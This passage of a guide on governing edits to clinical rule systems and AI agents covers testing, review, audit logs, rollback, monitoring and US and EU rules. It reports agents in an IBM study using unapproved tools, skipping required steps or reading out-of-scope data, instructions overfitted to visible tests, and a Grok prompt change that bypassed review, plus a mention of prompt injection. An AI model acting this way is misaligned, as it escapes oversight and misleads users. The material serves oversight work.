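Suwa and colleagues show how to check the rules affected by a single edit. In their example, someone had added one rule about a cancer drug's dose and deleted another. The dose depended on three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, so there were eight combinations. The program listed all eight with the rules that applied to each. It found one combination with conflicting rules, one with redundant rules and two with no rule at all.

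These checks find mistakes that ordinary testing misses. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal ran a checker called COVER on five systems that their developers considered finished and tested. A rule in a NASA fault-finding system could never apply, because its author had typed "off" instead of "on" in one condition. In a British system for planning patients' care, someone had introduced a new concept without updating all the older rules, which left one of them redundant. The same kind of check could have caught the empty conditions that stopped the lead-screening alerts in Boston.

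The rate of false alarms varies widely between systems. Menzies's *Knowledge maintenance* (1999) reproduces figures from this work showing that only 17 of 59 apparently missing rules in the care-planning system were real errors, compared with all 16 in a system for choosing 3M products. The simplest checks, such as looking for conditions that nothing can satisfy, are the fastest to run, and Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* reports that they also found the largest share of faults.

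None of these checks shows whether a rule is medically correct, so a rule with an outdated glucose limit would pass all of them. The checks also require rules in a formal language, so they don't work on an agent's natural-language instructions. For those, the nearest substitute is to ask a language model to look for contradictions.

### Building a collection of cases

The next step is to run cases through the edited system. Suppose the pathologist has narrowed the contamination rule to "If potassium is above 6.0, calcium is below 2.0 and creatinine is normal, comment 'Possible contamination, repeat the sample'." The collection could start like this:

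| Kind of case | Potassium | Calcium | Creatinine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case that prompted the edit | 7.2 | 1.1 | Normal | "Possible contamination, repeat the sample" |
| A near neighbour | 7.2 | 2.3 | Normal | No comment about contamination |
| An old case | 4.1 | 2.3 | Normal | "Suggests diabetes", as before, because glucose is high |
| A rare, dangerous case | 7.2 | 1.9 | High | "Suggests kidney impairment, treat urgently" |

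Testing an edit on the case that prompted it shows only that the edit does what the expert wanted. Testing it on similar cases shows where it stops applying. Preece describes a method for choosing these cases, based on the idea that mistakes in rules are more often subtle than gross. For example, an expert is more likely to write "above" instead of "at least" than to name the wrong blood test. For each numerical condition, the method tests the limit itself, values just above and below it, and values far above and below it. For "potassium is above 6.0", these could be 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 9.0 and 3.0.

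Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since two conditions need up to 25 cases and three need up to 125. A pathologist could instead vary one value at a time, which takes about 15 cases for three conditions.

Agents need a different kind of neighbouring test case, because rewording a request can change their answers. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, recommends at least three tests for each decision an agent makes. One checks the required action, another makes the same request in different words, and a third changes only the fact the decision depends on. The pathologist might ask "Why is this potassium so high?" and "What explains the raised K?" about the same report, then ask again with the calcium changed to normal.

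Old cases should include many that the system has always handled correctly, which a set of cornerstone cases would leave out. Real cases reflect the problems that people bring to a system, and often have known answers. But Preece points out that they may not include hard or unusual cases, so he recommends inventing some to cover these. He warns that invented cases can be biased unless several experts help to write them.

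Testers need to search deliberately for the rare, dangerous cases, for instance in incident reports. Preece describes an approach that tests for faults in order of seriousness, starting with actions that could cause harm. Its example is a spacecraft system that might open an airlock when some of the crew aren't wearing spacesuits. The laboratory's equivalent is telling a doctor to wait for a second sample when the potassium really is high.

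### Who decides the right answer

The person who wrote an edit is poorly placed to judge it. Menzies warns against having a system's creators evaluate it by watching it run, because a "halo effect" prevents them from judging its value. The officers who tested Disciple also judged their own work.

Later events sometimes show whether a result was false. If a second blood sample taken soon afterwards has a normal potassium and the patient had no treatment in between, the first result was almost certainly false, whatever anyone thought at the time. The laboratory should test with such cases wherever it can.

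For the rest, a second pathologist can write the right comment before seeing what the system produced. If the two experts disagree, they can consult a guideline or ask a third. Cases they still can't settle should stay in the collection with a label, but the laboratory shouldn't count them as passes or failures. When experts grade finished comments instead, they shouldn't know which version of the system wrote them.

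### Comparing the old and new versions

Suppose the laboratory runs both versions on the same cases. Most cases come out the same way both times, so they don't help show which version is better. The cases that do help are the gains, which only the new version gets right, and the regressions, which only the old version gets right.

McNemar's test compares the two numbers. If the edit made no overall difference, each changed case would be equally likely to be a gain or a regression, like heads or tails on a fair coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

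```
McNemar's statistic = (gains − regressions)² / (gains + regressions)
```

If the edit made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. In one of Tank and Nama's tests of skills, there were 45 gains and 41 regressions. Compare that with 63 gains and 20 regressions, which is about the same number of changed cases:

| Gains | Regressions | Net gain | McNemar's statistic | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the edit made no difference |
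|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 41 | 4 | 16 / 86 = 0.19 | About 75% |
| 63 | 20 | 43 | 1,849 / 83 = 22.3 | About 1 in 400,000 |

The first result gives no reason to think the new version is better. The second is very strong evidence of a real improvement.

The edit may have had a large effect even if the result is as close as 45 to 41. It might have fixed 45 cases and broken 41 others, or the system's answers might simply vary from run to run. The laboratory can find out by running the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs differ on about 86 cases, chance explains the result. If they differ on only five, the edit has changed many answers, and someone should check what it changed.

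The test treats every case as independent, so ten reports from the same dialysis patient would make the evidence look stronger than it is. It also gives every case equal weight, however dangerous a mistake would be. A pathologist should therefore read all 20 regressions, which would take perhaps half an hour.

### What a perfect score allows

Suppose the new version makes no mistakes on 300 cases chosen at random from the laboratory's normal work. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the system failed on 1% of all cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be:

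```
0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5%
```

If all 300 test cases give correct results, the laboratory can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower rate. At 200,000 reports a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 wrong comments. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit, so ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

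The limit is much weaker for rare types of patient. If one report in 100 is for someone with kidney failure and high potassium, a random set of 300 will contain about three. Getting all three right is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% in that group, so the dangerous cases need their own collection. The laboratory should report results from that collection separately, because hand-picked cases don't show how often the system fails in normal work.

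### When the answers vary

One run per test case is enough for a rule engine, but a language-model agent might follow an instruction on nine runs and ignore it on the tenth. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive.

The tester first chooses a minimum success rate, then runs the case many times and calculates a range that probably contains the true rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole range is above the minimum and a fail if it is all below. If the range includes the minimum, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the pathologist wants the agent to check the calcium at least 90% of the time:

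| Successes in 100 runs | 95% range for the true success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 92% to 99% | Pass |
| 92 | 85% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 80 | 71% to 87% | Fail |

The second result would have met a simple pass mark of 90. Rather than accept it on that basis, the laboratory can run the case more times. If it can't, it should keep the old version, at least where a mistake could harm someone.

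Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per case, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Fifty cases would need about 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, that would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Most comments on a blood report would cost far less per run, but few laboratories could do that many runs for every edit.

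Testing costs less if it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three kinds of task, this cut the number of runs by 78%. Comparing the pattern of steps the agent takes, such as which tools it uses, also saves money because each run provides more information than a pass or fail. This method detected 86% of changes in behaviour in a comparison where pass-or-fail testing detected none. But a different pattern isn't necessarily worse, so someone still has to look at what changed.

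Rehan recommends fewer runs. An ordinary test should succeed on at least 9 of 10 runs, and a high-risk test on all 50 runs. He didn't try out these thresholds, and they are less strict than they sound. An agent that succeeds on 9 of 10 runs could have a true success rate as low as 61%, and one with no failures in 50 runs could still fail about 6% of the time.

### Fixed baselines and hidden tests

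If the laboratory compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can build up unnoticed. It should therefore also keep a fixed baseline, an approved version that later edits don't replace. For an agent, it should rerun the baseline's instructions alongside the new ones instead of relying on saved results. If both versions now do worse than the saved results, the model or its software has probably changed, and the edit may not have caused the decline.

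Testing becomes less reliable when the person or program revising the instructions can see the tests. A reviser who knows that one test has a potassium of 7.2 and a calcium of 1.1 may write instructions that work for those numbers and little else. This can happen unintentionally, because anyone who keeps rewording an instruction until the tests pass will tend to fit it to those tests.

In Rehan's method, test-driven agent definition, one language model turns a written specification into tests, and a second revises the agent's instructions until the agent passes the visible tests. The other tests stay hidden until the revision is finished. When the specification changes, the second model starts from the old instructions and is given only tests for the new version. Old tests of behaviour that should stay the same are also hidden, so they show whether the revision broke anything.

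Rehan tried this on four invented agents, including one for customer service and one for approving expenses, with three attempts at each version. For the original specifications, 11 of 12 attempts passed every visible test, and those 11 passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests. For the changed specifications, only seven of 12 passed every visible test. Those seven passed an average of 78% of the hidden tests, and the worst passed 51%.

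The visible tests alone would have given all these agents a perfect score. Some of the hidden tests may have been wrong, since the model that wrote them sometimes produced tests that contradicted each other. The agents preserved the old behaviour better, passing an average of 97% of the old tests, but this average also leaves out the five failed attempts.

Once the pathologist has seen and corrected a failure, that case is no longer a hidden test, so the laboratory needs a steady supply of new cases. A colleague could set aside a few real reports each month.

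Rehan also checked the tests themselves by having another model write deliberately faulty instructions, such as ones that let the agent skip an identity check, to see whether at least one visible test would fail. The tests caught most of these faults. But for the original version of an agent that helps on-call engineers, both finished sets of tests missed a fault that made the agent skip looking up the official procedure. The pathologist can do something similar by deleting "Check the calcium before blaming the kidneys" from a copy of the instructions and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, none of them checks that instruction.

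### Checking the steps as well as the answer

An agent can reach the right answer in the wrong way. It might correctly suggest contamination only because the doctor's question mentioned a suspect sample, without opening the calcium result. A process check tests the steps an agent took rather than its final answer.

*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026), an IBM study, measured how much difference this makes. Agents used two skills that divide a company's revenue among nine software applications according to how much computing each one uses. One skill also works out costs. The researchers tested three models in two agent programs with two versions of each skill's instructions, and ran each combination 10 times, for 240 runs in all.

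In 175 runs, the final numbers passed every check. But 162 of those runs (93%) broke at least one other check. The most common problems were these, and a run could have several:

| Problem | Runs affected, out of 162 | Possible laboratory equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent data or numbers | 106 | The comment is right, but the agent saves the wrong calcium in the patient's record |
| Missing step or required tool | 66 | The agent never opens the calcium result |
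| Tool outside the approved list | 55 | The agent uses a general file viewer to read the guidance |
| Repeated calls, or the wrong number of them | 43 | The agent looks up the same result twice |
| Wrong scope or filter | 13 | The agent reads the results of every patient on the ward |

The 93% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a run counted if it broke even one check, and the two skills had 104 and 80 checks. A run with a 99% chance of passing each of 104 independent checks would still break at least one about 65% of the time. Some of the unapproved tools were ordinary parts of the agent program, but even without the check for unapproved tools, all 162 runs broke at least one other check.

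Other failures came from questions the instructions left open. For example, the tests required the agent to record zero when it couldn't divide a computer's memory use between applications, but the instructions didn't make this clear. In such cases, the owner may need to correct the instructions or the test rather than the agent.

Vo and colleagues didn't rate how serious each deviation was, so the study can't show how many runs were unsafe. A deviation matters if it could produce a wrong answer in another case, or if it does harm that doesn't show in the answer. Skipping the calcium result is serious even when the comment is right, because the next patient's calcium may be different. A wrong number in the record can mislead later readers, and reading other patients' results is a breach of privacy. Looking up a result twice only wastes a little time and money. The laboratory should decide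 before testing which failed checks can block an edit, or its staff may be tempted to excuse the failures.

The study also shows that an edit needs testing with the same model and agent program that will use it. With GPT-5.6-Sol, a shorter version of the revenue instructions scored about one point higher than the full version in Claude Code but 13 points lower in OpenAI's Codex. The shorter version also left out some content, so length may not have caused these differences.

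### Language models as judges

Ordinary software can check whether an agent opened the calcium result or whether a comment contains the word "repeat". It is less reliable at recognising that "Please send another tube" means the same thing. A language model can make that comparison across thousands of comments, but it can make mistakes.

In the IBM study, a model judged answers only where requiring an exact match would have been too strict, such as when checking whether two database queries were equivalent. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of its verdicts and agreed with 57 (95%), but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. The reviewers had worked on the study themselves, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the models being tested. The result is encouraging for narrow questions, but it doesn't show that a model can replace an outside expert.

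Overall agreement can also be misleading when most answers are right. If 95% of the laboratory's comments are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time and miss every error. Before relying on a judge, the pathologist should give it comments with known mistakes, especially dangerous ones, and count how many it catches. Vo and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order and length of answers influenced models' verdicts, so when a judge compares two comments, the pathologist should present them in both orders.

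A judge works best with a narrow question, such as "Does this comment ask for a second sample?", and an answer that an expert has already approved. A pathologist should answer the medical question of whether the patient needs a second sample. An expert should also check the answers when a model drafts the test cases. Vo and colleagues cite research on programming tests in which 89% of the faulty tests that models wrote for one benchmark had the wrong expected answer, while the rest had an invalid input. The expert should therefore concentrate on the answers when reviewing such cases.

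Experts aren't a perfect standard either, and they are slow and expensive. A sensible division of the work is to have software check facts and steps, a model compare wording, and experts judge the dangerous cases, the regressions and a random sample of the rest.

### What an expert can run alone

An expert without programming skills can do much of this work, but some tests need help:

| Test | What the expert can do alone | Where the expert needs help |
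|---|---|---|
| Checks that need no cases | Run them and review the findings, if the rule software includes them | Connecting a separate checker to the rules |
| Case collection | Write cases and expected answers in a spreadsheet | Extracting a random sample from the laboratory's records |
| Comparing versions | Run a few dozen cases by hand, count gains and regressions, and calculate McNemar's statistic | Running hundreds of cases automatically |
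| Repeated runs | Repeat a few dangerous cases 10 times | Running 50 or 100 repeats of many cases |
| Testing the tests | Delete an important sentence from a copy and rerun the cases | Nothing, for a small collection |
| Process checks | Read the steps, if the agent displays them | Recording and checking the steps automatically |

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) shows why process checks usually need an engineer. The software it describes records each step an agent takes and compares it with the expected one. It can also replace the language model with scripted replies, so that the rest of the agent behaves the same way on every test. Tests with scripted replies help find faults in the surrounding software, but they can't show whether the real model will follow the pathologist's new sentence.

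*Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Dallas hospital divided the work of testing an alert between clinicians and technical staff. The alert reminds emergency nurses to check for trouble swallowing before giving medicine by mouth to a patient with a suspected stroke. The team wrote the tests as spreadsheet tables that clinicians could review. An analyst needed 15 to 60 minutes to fill in each table and another 10 to 15 minutes to load it into the testing software. Each new type of test also took one to two hours of work by someone who could write database queries. The software could then run more than 130 checks in about a second.

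After the alert passed its tests, the team ran it silently on live patients, recording when it would have appeared without showing it to nurses. It triggered too rarely because the rule checked for medicines scheduled at fixed times, while the emergency department often ordered them "as needed". The tests had missed this because they only compared the alert's settings with its specification, which had the same gap. The team corrected the rule and its test, then ran the alert silently for about 24 more hours before switching it on. A laboratory would probably need a longer silent trial for its contamination rule, since a single day might not include any contaminated samples.

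## Approving, recording, monitoring and undoing edits

After an edit passes its tests, someone has to decide whether to put it into use, and someone has to notice if it still goes wrong. In a small laboratory, the pathologist who wrote the edit could end up doing both, with no one else checking a rule that might affect thousands of reports.

### Who may change what

Edits differ in how much harm they can do. Rewording a polite request for a new sample can hardly hurt anyone, but changing when the system advises doctors to wait could delay treatment for a dangerous potassium. A laboratory could sort its edits like this:

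| Kind of edit | Example | Who approves it | What happens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that leaves the advice unchanged | "Repeat the sample" becomes "Please send a new sample" | The author | A quick test on a few cases |
| Ordinary medical knowledge | The narrower contamination rule | A second pathologist | The full collection of test cases |
| Something that many rules or other systems use | The limit below which calcium counts as "low" | A second pathologist and whoever maintains the software | The full collection and a silent trial |
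| A safety limit | "A person must see any potassium above 6.5 before the system advises waiting" | The head of the laboratory and another senior doctor | The same, plus a written case for the change |

Safety limits should be kept separate from the ordinary rules. If the potassium limit is a sentence in an agent's instructions, an expert tidying the file can delete it, and the model may ignore it even if it stays. It is safer for ordinary software to apply the limit after the rules or the model have produced a comment. Experts can then edit medical knowledge without risk of switching the limit off.

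Authors can misjudge which row an edit belongs in. A pathologist who shortens a comment by removing "treat urgently" may consider this only a wording change. The software can help by sending any edit that touches certain phrases, limits or conditions to a second reader, however the author classifies it.

An edit can also affect other systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, gives a hypothetical example. One hospital program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. If an update improves the estimates for older patients, the alarms may work less well, because their maker tested them with the old estimates. A reviewer therefore needs a list of everything that uses the knowledge under review.

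The EU's code of practice for companies that make the largest AI models names four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A laboratory could divide responsibility in the same way. The head of the laboratory would oversee the process, a named pathologist would own each group of rules, a technician would monitor the output, and someone who doesn't write rules would occasionally check that the others were doing their jobs.

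### What a second reader costs

While an edit waits for review, the mistake it would fix continues. Suppose 100 edits would each correct five wrong comments a day, and each waits two days for a second reader. The delay allows 1,000 wrong comments. Now suppose five of the edits are faulty, and each would spoil ten comments a day for 30 days before anyone noticed. If the reader catches three of the five, the review prevents 900 wrong comments, slightly fewer than the delay allows.

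Counting comments gives all mistakes equal weight, though. The review is clearly worth the wait if the old mistakes cause unnecessary blood tests and the faulty edits hide real emergencies, but probably not if both only affect wording. The laboratory can also avoid most of the harm from the delay by having a person check the affected reports until the review is finished, which in this example means five reports a day for each edit.

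There seems to be little direct evidence on how long experts' edits wait for review, or how many errors reviewers catch. The nearest figures come from programming. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that adopted AI tools completed 98% more code changes, but their review time rose by 91% and defects per developer by 9%. These are associations, so the tools may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a laboratory whose experts use a language model to draft edits should expect reviewing to become the slow step.

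Reviewers work faster when they know what an edit is for. Díaz and colleagues point out that if the reasoning behind a change exists only in someone's conversation with an AI assistant, the reviewer has to guess the purpose from the change itself. For example, a pathologist who sees only that "creatinine is normal" was added to a rule has to work out why. If the edit comes with the explanation "The old rule mistook kidney failure for contamination" and the report that revealed the problem, the pathologist can quickly think of other kidney patients whose cases would test the new rule.

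Urgent cases need a shorter approval process. A pathologist who finds a dangerous rule at night should be able to suspend it alone and have a colleague review the decision the next morning. Suspending a rule can also do harm, because it removes correct comments along with wrong ones. The software should therefore send the affected reports to a person until the colleague has reviewed the suspension.

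### An unauthorised change at xAI

A review procedure protects a system only if neither careless editors nor people deliberately corrupting the knowledge base can get around it.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented xAI's existing review process.

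The company announced three controls:

- It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees changing the instructions without review.
- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automatic systems had missed.

The second control addresses the stated cause most directly, but it is hard to judge because xAI didn't explain how the person got past the existing review. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the strange replies and that the problem lasted a few hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's brief censoring of some sources in February.

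Less than two months after the announcement, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the cause was a software update on 7 July that restored abandoned instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model. It later removed the old code and published the new instructions.

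Unlike the May failure, the July failure came from an update to the code that assembles the model's input, so a reviewer who read only the current instruction file might have seen nothing wrong. A laboratory should therefore record and compare the complete text that its agent receives. It should also delete abandoned instructions, because an update could revive them.

Two more incidents followed in August 2026, although neither clearly involved an edit. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes false accusations against Musk. Grok itself blamed prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a user or a web page as instructions, but a chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence. Days later, The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reported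 a technical glitch while xAI said its services remained operational, which can be true even when a chatbot produces nonsense.

### What the audit log should hold

Suppose a doctor asks in September why a March report attributed a patient's high potassium to contamination, and the rule has changed four times since March. To answer, the laboratory needs a record of its edits and a record of how the system produced each comment.

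For the edit that narrowed the contamination rule, the first record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text before | "If potassium is high and calcium is low, comment 'Possible contamination, repeat the sample'." |
| Text after | "If potassium is above 6.0, calcium is below 2.0 and creatinine is normal, comment 'Possible contamination, repeat the sample'." |
| Author and approver | Two named pathologists |
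| Reason | The old rule mistook kidney failure for contamination |
| Triggering case | The number of the report that revealed the mistake |
| Test results | Gains, regressions and results for the dangerous cases, with the version of the test collection |
| Expected effect | Fewer contamination comments, about 10 a day instead of 14 |
| Versions | Rule software, list of test codes and, for an agent, the model, agent program, tools and search index |
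| Time in use | When the edit went live and when anyone replaced or suspended it |

The software should fill in the names, times, versions and both texts automatically, and nobody should be able to alter old entries. Automatic logs can be faulty, as the one behind Boston's lead-screening alert was, so someone should occasionally test the log by making a harmless edit and looking it up.

Only the author can give the reason for an edit, and this entry is the most likely to be useless, such as "updated rule". The approver can refuse an edit until a stranger could understand the reason.

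The second record covers individual answers. For a rule engine, it needs the patient's results at the time, the version of the rules and the list of rules that applied. For an agent, it also needs the full text the model received, including any retrieved passages, and each step the agent took. Without these, the laboratory might know what its guidance contained in March but not whether the search found the right paragraph. Even a complete record may not let the laboratory reproduce an agent's comment exactly, but it shows what information the model received.

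These records contain patients' data, so the laboratory has to limit who can read them. It can log the report number of the case that prompted an edit instead of copying the patient's details.

### Undoing an edit

An exact rollback returns the system to an earlier state. For rules, this means restoring the earlier rules along with any lists or codes they depend on. For an agent, it means restoring the instructions, documents, search index, tools and settings, and running the same version of the model. If the model's maker has withdrawn that version, restoring the old text may not restore the old behaviour.

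Removing a single edit is often harder than restoring an earlier version. Suppose a bad rule went live on Monday and colleagues made three good edits by Friday. Restoring the version from before the bad rule would remove all four edits. Deleting only the bad rule keeps the good edits but leaves an untested combination. In ripple-down rules, one of the later edits may even be an exception to the bad rule and have no effect without it. Either way, the laboratory should rerun its tests afterwards.

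A rollback also doesn't change reports that have already been sent. If the bad rule affected ten reports a day for a week, 70 reports have gone to doctors, some of whom may have acted on them. The laboratory should be able to use the log to list those patients within minutes, so that a pathologist can correct the reports and telephone about the dangerous ones. The rule's effects can also remain inside the system. A colleague may have written an exception to work around it, an agent may have saved a false lesson from it, and someone may have added the rule's comments to training examples.

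The laboratory should practise a rollback before it needs one. The exercise could start from a made-up bad edit and end only when staff have listed all the affected reports.

### Watching how often each comment appears

If a rule silently stops working, it will produce fewer comments. Software can check every rule's comment count every day, because this doesn't require judging whether any single comment is right.

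Suppose the contamination rule normally comments on about ten reports a day, or 70 a week. If the reports arrive independently, the weekly count will vary by chance, with a typical deviation of about the square root of 70, or 8.4. A common alarm setting is three times that deviation:

```
expected in one week    70     alarm below 45 or above 95
expected in four weeks  280    alarm below 230 or above 330
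```

If the rule stops completely, one day without alerts is enough to raise suspicion, since that would happen by chance about once in 22,000 days. A partial failure takes longer to detect. The outdated drug code in Boston removed 29% of the alerts while it lasted. The same loss here would reduce the weekly count to about 50, which is still within the normal range, but the four-week count would be about 199, well below the lower limit.

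Rare comments are much harder to monitor this way. A comment that appears once a month on average will be missing from more than a third of months by chance. For the rules that produce rare comments, it is better to run a stored test case through the live system every day and check that the comment appears.

In their study of 226 alert rules in Portland, Kassakian and colleagues examined five years of counts, about 8,300 monthly totals, by having experts read graphs and by applying statistical limits like those above. Only four of the 21 anomalies they found proved to be malfunctions. All four came from mistakes in managing the system's knowledge, such as accidentally adding and then removing a drug code.

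Experts reading graphs did well but took a lot of time. The statistical method suited only 154 of the rules (68%). For these, its reported sensitivity was 95%, but only 29% of its warnings were right. The 95% can't be a share of the four confirmed malfunctions, so it probably measures agreement with the experts' readings. A laboratory that uses automatic limits should therefore expect to investigate several false alarms for each real fault, which is tolerable if it gets only a few warnings a month.

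Other statistical methods also look promising. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six methods on malfunctions in four systems like these. All six identified the faults, but the researchers already knew the faults were there.

The most recent work, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, using data from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all staff dismissals. Eight of the 11 had been stable throughout, and three had risen sharply.

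One of those three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. It began firing much more often in April 2023, but the technical team found no error in its logic and no recent edit. The hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against Covid-19. The alert had also started as a tool for infection control staff, and someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses, many of whom thought it was outside their job. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control staff only.

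None of the more than thirty experts on the panel had been familiar with this alert. The clinic already had a committee for approving new alerts, with a follow-up report due within three months, but the study concluded that each alert also needs an owner for as long as it is in use. One limitation is that the study ranked alerts by how often staff dismissed them, so an alert that had stopped appearing wouldn't have come near the top of the list.

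The counts are more informative if an author predicts an edit's effect before it goes live, as in the log entry above. If the Portland staff who added drugs to an alert's list had written down "should go down", they would have noticed the mistake when the count doubled in the first week.

Counts can't show whether the comments go to the right patients, so someone still has to read some reports. For example, if a rule adds ten comments a day and an edit makes it miss five contaminated samples and wrongly comment on five patients with kidney failure, the total stays at ten.

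### Reading a sample of reports

Suppose a bad rule affects ten reports a day, and the laboratory has a pathologist check a random 5% of all reports. The chance that none of the affected reports gets checked in a week is:

```
0.95^70 = 0.028, or about 2.8%
```

That sounds reassuring, but the pathologist also has to notice the mistake. A comment that wrongly suggests contamination looks perfectly normal, and the reader may have already looked at a hundred correct ones that day. If the reader notices the mistake only half the time, each affected report has a 2.5% chance of exposing it instead of 5%:

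| Affected reports a day | How often a reader notices the mistake | Chance that nobody catches it in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always | 2.8% |
| 10 | Half the time | 17% |
| 10 | One time in five | 49% |
| 1 | Always | 70% |
| 1 | Half the time | 84% |

The laboratory can estimate the middle column by adding a few invented reports with known mistakes to the reader's list and counting how many the reader catches.

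Random checking is also an inefficient way to monitor a new rule. In a laboratory with 200,000 reports a month, checking 5% means reading about 330 reports a day, of which fewer than one on average would have a comment from the bad rule. The rule adds comments to only ten reports a day, so reading all of them is a much better use of a pathologist's time for the first week or two. The pathologist should also check some reports with a high potassium and no contamination comment, to find cases the rule missed.

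After that, random checks are still useful for finding problems nobody expected, especially in laboratories that release most of their reports unchecked.

### Changes after release in US law

Some edits also need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

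The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The previous edition, from December 2024, explains when a change needs a new application. If the change is in the authorised plan and the manufacturer follows the agreed method, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application but must document the change and its analysis. If the change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer must check whether the ordinary rules require an application. If the change is in the plan but fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer will probably need a new application before release.

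The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA would generally treat a device as adulterated and misbranded if its authorised plan were broken. These are violations of federal law, and the FDA could seek to seize the device or obtain a court order.

For the pathologist's contamination rule, a plan might let experts change the calcium limit within a stated range if the new version passes a fixed set of cases and misses no true emergencies. It probably couldn't let them "improve the rules as needed", because under the guidance a plan should describe specific changes. The duties fall on the manufacturer, so a laboratory that buys the software should get a written list of the edits it may make. The laboratory should also ask whether the product is a medical device, since US law excludes some software, and whether the guidance applies, since it covers only devices that contain an AI model.

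### Changes after release in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some medical devices and systems for selecting job applicants. A provider must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". As CERRE explains, this is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

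An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, even if it keeps a person in charge. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

It is unclear whether an ordinary expert's edit counts as a substantial modification. In a very similar example from CERRE, a company's staff use the vendor's settings screen to change how a recruitment system scores candidates. The system's risks may change, although nobody has touched its code or training data. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification and asks for official guidance. It also lists new instructions that unlock new abilities, and changes to safety thresholds, among the changes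 that can alter a system's risks. The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised, and companies benefit from clear and narrow rules, but the uncertainty it describes is real.

| Edit to a high-risk system | US, if the software is a medical device | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the calcium limit within a range approved in advance | Follow the plan and document the change | Not a substantial modification if the first assessment foresaw it |
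| Removing the check for kidney failure | Probably a new application | Probably a new assessment, because it affects accuracy and safety |
| Letting software that writes comments also decide which results to release | Probably a new application, because the intended use changes | Probably a new assessment, because the purpose changes |

The EU has postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Laboratories should use the time to get their vendors to describe expected edits in the first assessment, so that routine corrections don't count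 as substantial changes.

### Who answers for harm

These rules determine who must get permission for a change. Who must compensate an injured patient depends on each country's law, and few courts have had to decide such a case.

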